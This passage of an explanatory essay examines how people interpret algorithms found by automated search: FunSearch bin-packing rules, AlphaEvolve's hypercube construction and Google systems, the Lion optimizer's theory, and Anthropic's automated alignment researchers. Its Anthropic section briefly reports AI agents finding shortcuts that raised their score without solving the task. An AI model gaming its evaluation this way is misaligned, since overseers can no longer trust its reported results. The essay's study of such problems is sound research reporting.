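Herrmann and Pallez take their test of interpretability from a 2016 paper by Kim and colleagues, which calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Anyone with a calculator can work out c14's next choice by following its four lines, so the word "efficiently" matters. Herrmann and Pallez ask whether someone who had only read the code could have predicted that the rule would beat BestFit. They answer no for c14 and for the rule from Evolution of Heuristics, but found c12's performance relatively easy to interpret.

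This is a stricter standard than the one Romera-Paredes and colleagues used when they compared programs with lists of numbers, and "tend to" allows for exceptions. Two specialists and three rules are also a small sample, and experiments with more readers better show how well people understand code in general. Still, c14 was FunSearch's best rule for the Weibull items. The search rewarded low bin counts and, to some extent, short code, and a rule can achieve both without a person being able to see why it works.

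### A better rule with two thresholds

Once Herrmann and Pallez knew that both rules avoid medium-sized gaps, they could write a simple rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. If some bin would keep no more than *a* units, use the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose among the bins that would keep at least *b* units, using FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there are no such bins, open a new one.

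For the evenly spread items, the best values were *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, with FirstFit in the second step. This rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average and 2.71% fewer than BestFit. For the Weibull items, the best choice was *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, with WorstFit. It used 0.12% fewer bins than c14 and 3.39% fewer than BestFit. Several other pairs of values did about as well.

Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule also worked on other distributions of item sizes. They tried several more uniform and Weibull distributions, choosing new thresholds for each, and the best version of the rule beat BestFit and all the evolved rules every time. On one of the Weibull distributions, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on their graph.

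This comparison favours the new rule, because Herrmann and Pallez retuned its thresholds but left c12 and c14 fixed. They say their rule is just as specialised once its thresholds are set. But retuning it takes a few minutes on a laptop, while adapting c14 would require knowing which part of the formula to change or running the search again. According to the supplement to the FunSearch paper, one two-million-sample experiment on a different problem costs $800 to $1,400.

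Herrmann and Pallez can also say when their rule will do badly. It works well only when there are many items and few of them are small. If every item is smaller than *b*, the rule can leave nearly *b* units empty in every bin. With *b* = 24 and a capacity of 150, it could then use up to about 19% more bins than necessary.

All this came from studying what a search had found, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues intended. They described a loop in which FunSearch produces a solution, researchers look for interesting features in it, and those features guide the next search. Herrmann and Pallez accept that their work seems to support this approach, and that knowing in advance that BestFit could be beaten may have helped them. They object to the phrase "mathematical discovery" because they found no earlier research on bin packing with these item sizes. In their view, FunSearch beat BestFit on a problem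 that nobody had tried to solve. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found no work that built on the evolved rules.

### A program that mathematicians could explain

AlphaEvolve presented a group of mathematicians with a similar puzzle, which they solved completely. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) studied the possible orderings of *n* objects, which mathematicians arrange in a network called the Bruhat order. Swapping two objects that are still in their original order moves you up the network. The part of the network between two orderings sometimes has the shape of a hypercube, a cube in any number of dimensions. The group wanted to know how large such a hypercube could be.

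The best pairs of orderings they could construct by hand scored about 2*n* on a related measure that computers can calculate quickly. They tried FunSearch first, and it roughly matched that score. One of its programs returned three orderings when the task called for two, and the scoring code ignored the third. They then ran AlphaEvolve, which scored each program on every *n* from 10 to 50. Overnight, it found a program whose scores grew faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs and would have cost about $70 at public prices.

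Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians, described this at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) recalls that they had a program that performed well but did not know why. They spent several days working out what it did, which Williamson compares to decompiling, or turning machine code back into something a person can follow.

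Much of the program turned out to be irrelevant. It contained an optimisation routine that the mathematicians believe almost never ran, and a search through many possible constructions that always ended with the same one. When *n* is a power of two, that construction writes each position number in binary and reverses the digits. For eight objects, the positions run from 0 to 7 and each has three binary digits, so position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. This gives the ordering 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second ordering is the same list backwards, and the hypercube between them has 12 dimensions.

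For 1,024 objects, the construction gives a hypercube of 5,120 dimensions, while the earlier method would have given 2,044. Ellenberg and colleagues proved that the construction works for every power of two and that the hypercube's dimension is at least half the largest possible. Their proof is an ordinary written one about the construction, so nobody has to trust the program or explain the rest of its code.

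The group had already found the pair for eight objects by hand, without noticing the binary pattern. AlphaEvolve's logs contained earlier programs that used digit reversal directly. Those programs scored low because they did badly when *n* was not a power of two, and the winning program did not descend from them. Someone who traced only the winner's ancestors would have missed the clearest versions of the idea.

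The program was easy to interpret, far better than earlier constructions and correct for sizes nobody had tested. Ellenberg and colleagues think this combination is probably not a coincidence. The program would have all three properties if the search had found a simple mathematical pattern. Herrmann and Pallez found only a rough tendency with c14.

Some results may have no simple explanation. FunSearch's best-known mathematical result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, no three of which lie on a line. A computer can confirm this by checking all of the roughly 22 million groups of three points. The program that generates the set is readable, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified it by hand into an explicit construction. But Ellenberg, who also worked on FunSearch, and the other mathematicians write that they have no satisfying explanation for why the set is so large,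 and that there may not be one.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEVO*, try to automate the explanation. Their system evolves an algorithm by its score alone, then searches the literature and writes a paper explaining why it works. They report that none of the citations were fabricated. This shows the cited papers exist, but an explanation also has to predict what the algorithm will do in new cases, as Herrmann and Pallez's explanation of c12 did.

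### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres, training code and chips

FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of up to several hundred lines, in any programming language, and Google uses it on the systems that run and train its AI models.

One of its rules helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. This is bin packing with two kinds of space, processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining processors are stranded, because no other job can use them. Google DeepMind published the rule, which fits on a few lines. It calculates the shares of a machine's free processors and free memory that the job would take, then adds the two shares and both ratios between them. The machine with the smallest total gets the best score.

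Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Free on the machine | Share of processors | Share of memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 |
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 20 processors, 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.2 = 5.8 |

The third machine does worst because the job would take half its memory but only a tenth of its processors, which could leave 18 processors idle for lack of memory. The ratios therefore have a clear purpose. The reasons for ranking the first machine above the second, and for counting all four numbers equally, are less obvious, and Google DeepMind's description of the rule doesn't give them. The code also calls the two shares "residuals", although they measure what the job would use, not what would remain.

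Google's existing scheduler limits the damage a bad rule could do, because it first works out which machines can run the job and the evolved rule only ranks those. Engineers tested the ranking in a simulator on past workloads, and then on recent workloads that the search had not used. After installing it across all of Google's data centres, they found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025, it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind.

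AlphaEvolve changed only how the matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini divides a large multiplication into smaller blocks. This meant the search could make the routine slower but could not change what it computes. Google collected the matrix sizes its engineers used, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half to test the result. The search achieved a 23% speedup after days of automated experiments, whereas engineers had previously spent months on such tuning.

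A chip circuit needs a stronger check because nobody can correct it once the chip is made. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Google required verification that the new circuit still did the same job, and its chip designers also confirmed the change. Google's other design tools later found the same saving independently. AlphaEvolve wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, and Google DeepMind says this helped the engineers trust it.

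Google could have scheduled jobs with deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose machines. It preferred AlphaEvolve's code because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and install. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had made a similar case for evolved code, noting that neural networks often need special hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. If a job ends up on a strange machine, an engineer can recalculate the scores by hand and see which number was responsible. This is easier than with c14 because each machine's score depends only on the job and that machine. Google DeepMind doesn't report testing how well its engineers can predict the rule's effects across a whole data centre.

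Google DeepMind reported that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of fast memory. Another of its rules cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it reorganises stored data. The announcement doesn't include the code or the checks behind these gains.

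## The Lion optimizer: found by search, explained afterwards

AlphaEvolve's change to Gemini's training code affected how fast training ran but not what it computed. Google had earlier used program search on the optimizer, which does affect what a model learns. In 2023 the search produced Lion, a rule that fits in six lines of code.

A neural network contains weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and measures its error, or loss. For each weight, it then computes a gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The optimizer turns the gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

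AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, called weight decay. According to *Navigating LLM Valley*, the two averages take about 8 gigabytes of memory per billion weights.

### How the search worked

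In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote each optimizer as a short program built from about 45 mathematical functions. Their search started with 1,000 copies of AdamW. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one line of the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest. Random sampling would not have worked, because the best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

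The search scored each program by using it to train a tiny network, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The training jobs people care about can be more than 10,000 times larger. Some searches kept finding programs that scored better on the tiny tasks but worse on larger ones, and in half of 50 runs this began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger and, if they beat the baseline there, on one 100 times larger. The search used about 3,000 chip-days.

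### From 21 lines to six

The winning program had 21 lines. Some had no effect, such as one that calculated the tangent of 1.457, a value the program never used. An automatic check found these lines, and removing them left 12. Chen and colleagues then cut the program to six lines by hand. The justification for these changes varied.

| Change made by hand | Justification | Same results as before? |
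|---|---|---|
| Replace *m* divided by √(*m* × *m*) with the sign of *m* | A number divided by its own size is 1 or −1 | Yes, except when *m* is 0 and the original divides 0 by 0 |
| Drop a line that stores a value in *m* | The next step overwrites *m* before using it | Yes |
| Stop limiting the gradient's overall size and taking its arcsine | Quality did not drop in tests | No |
| Merge two averaging steps, with constants near 0.9 and 1.1, into one with 0.99 | Algebra, with rounded constants | Only roughly |

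The rounding in the last row matters. The raw program's constants were 0.9000 and 1.1091, whose product is 0.998, not 0.99. With 0.99, an old gradient loses half its influence on the running average in about 69 steps, compared with about 390 with the raw constants. The published test results are for the six-line version, so they don't depend on the two programs being equivalent. But someone who studies that version to learn why the search's own program scored well is studying a somewhat different program.

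### The update rule

Lion applies these three lines to every weight at every step:

```
c     = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
x_new = x − η·(sign(c) + λ·x)
m_new = β2·m + (1 − β2)·g
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The weight |
| g | Its gradient on the current batch |
| m | The momentum, a running average of past gradients, which starts at 0 |
| c | A mixture of the momentum and the current gradient |
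| sign(c) | 1 if c is positive, −1 if it is negative, 0 if it is zero |
| η | The learning rate |
| λ | The strength of weight decay |
| β1, β2 | Averaging constants, normally 0.9 and 0.99 |

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its momentum is −0.1 and its gradient is 2. Then c is −0.09 + 0.2 = 0.11, and its sign is 1. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.4875. A gradient of 2,000 would have given the same new weight, because the update uses only the sign of c. The gradient's size does affect the momentum, so it can influence later steps.

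Using two averaging constants gives the current gradient about 11 times the weight of the previous one, while the momentum still averages gradients over many steps. When Chen and colleagues used a single constant instead, a small image model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.2%.

Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. In tests reported at its release, Lion raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points, and one image generator matched AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Google was already using it in a model for search advertising. Chen and colleagues also reported that Lion had little advantage on an older type of image network, and probably none with batches smaller than 64. On their largest language-model dataset, it predicted text no better than the optimizer they compared it with.

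A programmer could follow every line of Lion, but nobody had said what optimisation problem it solved when weight decay was on. In ordinary gradient descent, weight decay means that training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squares of the weights. This explanation doesn't apply to Lion, because Lion takes the sign of the gradients before adding the decay.

### Interpreting evolved code by experiment

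Some of the same researchers had already worked out a procedure for interpreting programs like this. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved whole learning algorithms from empty programs, using only basic mathematical operations. They then interpreted the results in four steps:

1. Remove instructions that cannot affect the output.
2. Look for pieces of code that appear in several independent searches, since these are probably useful.
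3. Delete such a piece from the program and see whether performance falls.
4. Insert it into a simpler program and see whether performance rises.

They compared the last two steps to the way biologists study genes by knocking them out or adding them.

Repeated searches can also show when a piece of code is useful. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches produced programs that added random noise inside the network, a known way to stop a model memorising its data. With 800 examples, none of 30 did. With little time for training, all 30 searches found programs that gradually lowered the learning rate, compared with 3 of 30 with more time.

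These experiments can show that a piece of code helps without showing why. On tasks with ten image categories, 24 of 30 programs set the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, while none did in the comparison runs. Real and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

The researchers also found code that was misleadingly easy to explain. A program might set its learning rate to the product of a vector with itself, and a reader might look for a geometric reason. But the product may just have happened to equal a good value on the tasks used in the search. The value would change on new tasks, so the researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace each with a tunable constant.

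### What Lion minimises

A different group, at the University of Texas at Austin, explained Lion mathematically. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The limit follows from the second line of the rule. Rearranged, the line says that the new weight is (1 − ηλ)x − η·sign(c). Since sign(c) is never larger than 1 in size, and ηλ is less than 1 in practice,

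|x_new| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|x| + η.

Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

|x_new| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(|x| − 1/λ).

So if a weight is beyond the limit, the excess shrinks by at least the fraction ηλ at every step, and once the weight is within the limit, it stays there. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2. A weight that starts at 10 has an excess of 8, and each step multiplies that excess by at most 0.995. After 100 steps the weight is at most 6.85, and after 1,000 steps it is at most 2 + 8 × 0.995^1000, or about 2.05. These bounds hold whatever the gradients are, even if a bug makes them meaningless.

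It is harder to show that Lion minimises the loss within these limits, but the basic reason it does is that the sign term always moves a weight by η, while weight decay moves it by ηλ|x|. Inside the limits, ηλ|x| is smaller than η, so the sign term determines which way the weight moves, however small the gradient is. The weight keeps moving in the direction that lowers the loss until it reaches either a low point, where the sign flips back and forth, or the limit.

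The Austin team illustrated this with two weights and the loss (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂², which is lowest when the first weight is 1.5 and the second is 0. The table shows where the first weight settles under Lion and under gradient descent with the same weight decay.

| λ | Lion's limit | Lion settles near | Gradient descent settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

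With λ = 0.5, gradient descent compromises between low loss and small weights. Lion makes no such compromise, because 1.5 is within its limit.

For a general proof, the team needed a quantity that never rises during training, which mathematicians call a Lyapunov function. The loss itself can rise for a while when momentum carries a weight past a low point, so they added to it a positive multiple of |m| + λxm for each weight. Within the limits, this term is never negative, and it is zero when the momentum is zero. The team proved that the total never rises if the steps are infinitely small and the gradients are exact. They found this function by working backwards from known inequalities "with some guesswork".

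### Convergence with real steps and noisy gradients

The Austin team proved a similar result for steps of ordinary size, with an error that shrinks with the learning rate. They still assumed exact gradients, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a batch of examples.

*Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) summarises two later results that allow for this noise. In 2024, Dong and colleagues proved that Lion approaches points satisfying the standard conditions for a minimum when the weights must stay within limits. They extended this to problems without limits by assuming that the loss grows without bound as the weights do. In 2025, Sfyraki and Wang showed that Lion is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, known since 1956, but their guarantee needs large batches. The example above shows the connection, since each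 step moves the weight 0.5% of the way towards either 2 or −2.

Jiang and Zhang removed both extra assumptions. They assume that the loss is smooth, that the gradient estimates are right on average, and that the noise in those estimates is bounded. Under these conditions, their upper bound on the average gradient size is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. A small gradient means that small changes to the model's parameters hardly lower the loss, but other parameters may still give a lower loss.

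Their theorem also requires the weights to start no larger than the learning rate η, and λ to be at most 1/(2ηT), where T is the number of steps. A weight can then grow to at most ηT, while the limit 1/λ is at least 2ηT, so no weight reaches the limit.

Some of Google's published settings meet this restriction and others don't. For one image classifier, the Google team used η = 0.0001 and λ = 10 for about 90,000 steps, but the theorem allows λ only up to about 0.06. The Austin team's limit on each weight is tight here, at 0.1, and probably explains something about the classifier. For a language model with 7.5 billion weights, Google used the same learning rate and λ = 0.01 for about 100,000 steps. The limit was therefore 100, but no weight could have grown by more than 10, so the limit cannot explain anything about this model.

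All these results are ordinary written proofs. Even a machine-checked version would show only that Lion approaches a certain kind of point under stated assumptions, not that the trained model is good.

### Predicting and redesigning Lion

With this explanation, users can predict what changing λ will do. The Google team had advised them to choose λ so that ηλ stays about the same as with AdamW. The inequality shows that ηλ sets how quickly large weights shrink, but the limit depends only on λ. For example, η = 0.0001 with λ = 10 and η = 0.0002 with λ = 5 have the same product, but the limit is 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

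The Austin team checked such predictions on a small image classifier. With λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. In another experiment, raising λ sped up training without changing the final training loss until λ passed 0.56. Above that value the loss rose, as it should once the limit excludes the best weights. The ideal λ sets the limit at the largest weight in the best solution, but people don't usually know that weight before training.

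The proof also works for Lion-K, a family of related rules that replace the sign with other functions. Each function comes with its own limit or penalty. If the rule ignores small values of c instead of taking their sign, training gains a penalty that pushes weights towards exactly zero. A designer who wants many zero weights can therefore start with this penalty and derive the rule from it.

The family turned out to include Muon, a newer optimizer that treats weights as matrices. Before each step, Muon changes the update matrix so that it stretches no input by more than a factor of 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) uses the Lion-K theory to show that Muon with weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. The limit is again 1/λ, and it follows directly from the inequality for Lion if |x| is the greatest stretch of a matrix instead of the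 size of a single weight.

### What remains unexplained

The theory concerns the training loss, but people mostly want good results on new data. Google's image classifier had a higher training loss with Lion than with AdamW, at 0.75 compared with 0.61, yet it was more accurate on new images, at 77.4% compared with 75.5%. The Google team suggested that taking the sign adds useful noise. They also found that small random changes to the finished weights did less harm to the Lion model, raising its loss to 1.37 compared with 3.74 for AdamW. Models with this kind of robustness often do well on new data, but this doesn't explain why Lion produces it. (What such a trained model has learned is a separate question, which even a full explanation of the optimizer would leave open.)

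The theory also doesn't explain why Lion suits some networks better than others. The Austin team tried a range of Lion-K rules on three networks. The original sign rule did best on the two transformers, one for images and one for text, but the ranking was reversed on an older type of image network. The team points out that Google's search used transformers, so it may have found a rule that suits transformers. They also don't know whether it is a coincidence that a random search found a rule with such a tidy theory.

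Lion did poorly when Li, Feng and colleagues compared 16 optimizers in *OPTScientist* (2026). They used each one to train a language model with 1.1 billion weights for 3,000 steps. The score is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| RS-MR, found by OPTScientist | 0.798 |
| Muon | 0.803 |
| AdamW | 0.898 |
| Lion | 0.920 |
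| Gradient descent with momentum | 1.149 |

This result comes from one model and a short run. *Navigating LLM Valley* warns that such comparisons depend heavily on how carefully people tune each optimizer, and that reported gains may shrink in fairer or larger tests. Still, Lion's theory gave no reason to expect it to lose to AdamW here or to win in Google's tests.

### Searching in a typed language

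OPTScientist tries to avoid the clean-up that Lion needed by restricting what the search can write. Four language-model agents propose ideas, write candidate optimizers, test them and review the results. They write in a small language made for optimizers, with named operations such as "normalise each row". A simplified version of Muon takes four lines:

```
meta kind = Mat2D
hparam b = 0.95
state momentum = b * momentum + (1 - b) * grad
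update = polar(momentum)
```

The first line specifies that the program is for weights arranged in a matrix, and the second sets a constant. The third updates the momentum, and *polar* performs Muon's matrix step. The language is typed, meaning every value has a declared or inferred kind, such as a single number, a row or a matrix. Before training, a compiler checks that the kinds fit together. It rejects a program that applies *polar* to a single number or produces an update with a different shape from the weights.

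This mainly makes the results readable. The programs are short and use operations that specialists know by name. Google's search for Lion also rejected programs whose shapes didn't match, but it combined low-level functions such as arcsine and cosh, so people had to work out which combinations were meaningful.

The compiler also verifies the program, but against a very weak specification that covers its form and not whether training will work. If the last line were "update = 0 − polar(momentum)", the kinds would still fit, but the optimizer would push the loss up. Only a training run, which is an outcome test, would reveal the mistake.

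Writing the winning program, RS-MR, in this language does not ensure that people understand why it works. RS-MR normalises each row of the momentum, applies Muon's matrix step, and then weakens the update in blocks of the matrix where it disagrees with the current gradient. Li and colleagues explain what each part is for, but leave the theoretical reason RS-MR beats Muon to future work. The Lion-K proof doesn't provide that reason, because it covers rules that apply one fixed function to a mixture of momentum and gradient, whereas RS-MR compares the two separately. Four other programs from the search also scored within 0.0001 bits per byte of RS-MR, so its score doesn't clearly distinguish it from them.

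## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: methods judged by their scores

OPTScientist's agents could write only optimizers, in a language that limited what they could express. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents change almost any part of a model's training, including the choice, order and labels of its training examples. They judged the resulting methods by a single score.

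The problem came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model (the teacher) labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model (the student) learns from those labels. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the mistakes, so a good method gets the student to use what it already knows and do better than the teacher.

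### Performance gap recovered

In the main task, the student had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The score, called performance gap recovered, compares three accuracies:

```
performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)
```

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right about 60% of pairs and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25. A student at 60% scores 0, and one at 58% scores −0.1.

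The score weights all mistakes equally, so a student that misjudges replies about cooking can get the same score as one that misjudges replies about medicine.

### Nine agents and two researchers

The teacher was a model with half a billion weights, and the student had four billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each starting from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much each example counts. They devised their own methods, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. None had access to the correct labels, so they tested each method by sending the student's answers to a server, which returned the score.

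Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked about 800 hours in total, which cost roughly $18,000, or $22 an hour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

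The human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test data into validation data, meaning data used to choose between methods. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 100 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about 0.03, the top score would be about 0.075 too high on average. That is small compared with the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. Agents also found shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected them.

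### A method with an obvious reason

Wen and colleagues published pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English, for five of the methods. They call most of the agents' ideas "very intuitive and simple". One of the five, MDL Curriculum, scored 0.68 and works like this:

1. Rank the examples by how confident the teacher is in its label.
2. Train the student on the more confident half, going through it twice.
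3. Continue training the same student on all the examples, going through them three times at half the learning rate.

A teacher that is 95% sure is probably right more often than one that is 55% sure. The student therefore starts with mostly correct labels, and the smaller steps later help it keep what it has learned when the less reliable labels arrive. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the idea that the best account of some data is the shortest. The pseudocode treats confident labels as the part of the data that is easiest to compress, but a reader can follow the method without this.)

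This reasoning also suggests that the method will fail if the teacher's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, because the first round of training would then use an arbitrary half of the data. If the teacher was confident only because it favored long replies, the student would start by learning to favor them too. The reasoning doesn't explain why the student should go through the first set twice and the second three times.

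### Overlap Density

Overlap Density scored 0.75. It is the only method that Wen and colleagues call "alien", and they don't explain why. It discards half the examples and trains the student on the rest with the teacher's labels unchanged, so its score depends on which half it keeps.

The method first runs each example through the untrained student and records the numbers inside one layer of the network. These numbers are the example's embedding, and examples that the student represents similarly have embeddings that are close together. The method then gives each example four scores.

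| Signal | Calculation | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Train a simple classifier to predict the teacher's labels from the embeddings, then try it on examples it hasn't seen | A label the classifier expects |
| Agreement | Find the examples with the closest embeddings and count how many have the same label | A label shared by most neighbours |
| Density | Take the inverse of the average distance to those neighbours | An example in a crowded region |
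| Moderate doubt | Compare the teacher's uncertainty with a target halfway between certainty and a coin toss | A label the teacher is fairly sure of, but not very sure |

The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights, and keeps the top half, balanced between the two possible labels.

A programmer can follow all of this. If nine of an example's ten nearest neighbours share its label, its agreement score is 0.9. It is less clear why the examples with the highest totals should be the best ones to learn from. The first two signals favour labels that fit patterns the student already sees, which should remove some of the teacher's random errors but may not remove its consistent ones. If the teacher always prefers longer replies, and the embeddings reflect length, its wrong labels will be easy to predict and will match their neighbours' labels.

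The fourth signal seems to address this problem. It measures the teacher's uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the teacher puts all the probability on one answer and 0.693 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The target is half the maximum, about 0.347, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target.

| Teacher's confidence in its label | Entropy | Squared distance from the target |
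|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.084 |
| 89% | 0.347 | 0.000 |
| 55% | 0.688 | 0.117 |

An example the teacher labels with 99% confidence gets almost three-quarters of the penalty of one it labels with 55% confidence. According to a comment in the pseudocode, this is because an overconfident teacher may be relying on a shortcut. But MDL Curriculum starts with the teacher's most confident labels because they are probably right. Both reasons sound sensible and both methods scored well, although they treat these labels in opposite ways.

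The scores don't show which reason is correct, because each method changes several things at once. Researchers could test whether a signal helps by deleting it and measuring the score again, as Real and colleagues did with evolved learning algorithms. Wen and colleagues write that the agents usually ran many such experiments and removed parts that contributed nothing, but the published description of Overlap Density gives no separate results for its four signals.

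### Measuring complexity

Wen and colleagues worried that agents would raise their scores by adding more and more tricks, which would make the methods hard to reproduce and too specific to one dataset. They tracked lines of code, lines of pseudocode, and Claude's rating of the code's complexity. All three rose with the scores at first, but later the scores kept improving while complexity stayed nearly the same.

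This helps anyone who has to read the code, but short code can still be hard to explain, as FunSearch's four-line rule c14 was.

### Why nobody could prove that the methods work

Nobody has written a specification for good supervision as exact as the one for sorting. "The student picks the better reply" isn't precise enough to check, because "better" depends on human judgement, which no formula gives for a new pair of replies. The researchers had labels for a limited set of pairs, so they could measure how often the student agreed with those labels, but they had no precise statement about all other pairs to try to prove.

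Proofs could cover parts of the work, such as whether Overlap Density keeps the half with the highest totals or whether the server calculates the score correctly. But a program could meet both specifications and still train a bad student. Proving something about the trained student is a separate problem. Even the theorems that later explained Lion don't cover performance on new data.

Wen and colleagues therefore relied on held-out data, examples that the student had not trained on. Some came from the same collections as the training data and some from different ones. A high score on held-out data shows that the student hasn't simply memorised its training examples. But testing on held-out data is still an outcome test, and some of the agents' shortcuts passed it even on data from different collections, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

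### Other datasets and a production model

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods, both developed on the chat task, to two new tasks. One was judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and the other was judging whether pieces of code worked. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
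| Best on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Worse than the teacher alone |

Wen and colleagues explain the failure on code by noting that the second method relies heavily on what the student can do before training, and that this student was much worse at judging code than mathematics. Someone who knew both facts could have predicted poor results on code, though probably not how poor.

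The researchers also tried a method called EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. Anthropic calls EM Posterior the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 on the chat task, while another published method scored 0.93. In production, it improved results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

EM Posterior corrects the teacher's labels. It estimates how often the teacher is right about examples of a given kind, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's prediction. The figures below are for a case where the teacher labels reply B as better and is right 70% of the time.

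| Student's initial belief that A is better | Odds for A before the teacher's label | Odds for A afterwards | Resulting belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71 | 63% |
| 52% | 1.08 to 1 | 1.08 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.46 | 32% |

The student's preference is strong enough to overturn the teacher's label in the first row but not in the second. In the production trial, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model in the wrong way, by having it choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first.

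Because people understood how EM Posterior works, they could find the likely cause of its failure and suggest a repair. They had not foreseen the failure, and they didn't test the repair.

### "Alien science"

Anthropic raises the possibility that automated researchers will eventually produce an "alien science". In April 2026, according to Anthropic, people could still interpret what the agents had done and why. The company worries that over time the ideas could become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people would struggle to notice.

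Wen and colleagues say the ideas were still understandable because the methods used familiar material, such as the student's outputs, consistency checks and probability theory. Understanding and checking a method took them far less time than coming up with it would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

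This is the researchers' judgement of their own understanding, and they don't report testing it. They could have asked colleagues to read the pseudocode and predict, before running the methods, which ones would work on code. The comparison with the time needed to invent a method is also a weak standard, because people can quickly arrive at a wrong explanation.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's follow-up in August required agents to write down their reasons in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). Five agents worked on each problem, and each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one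 chip.

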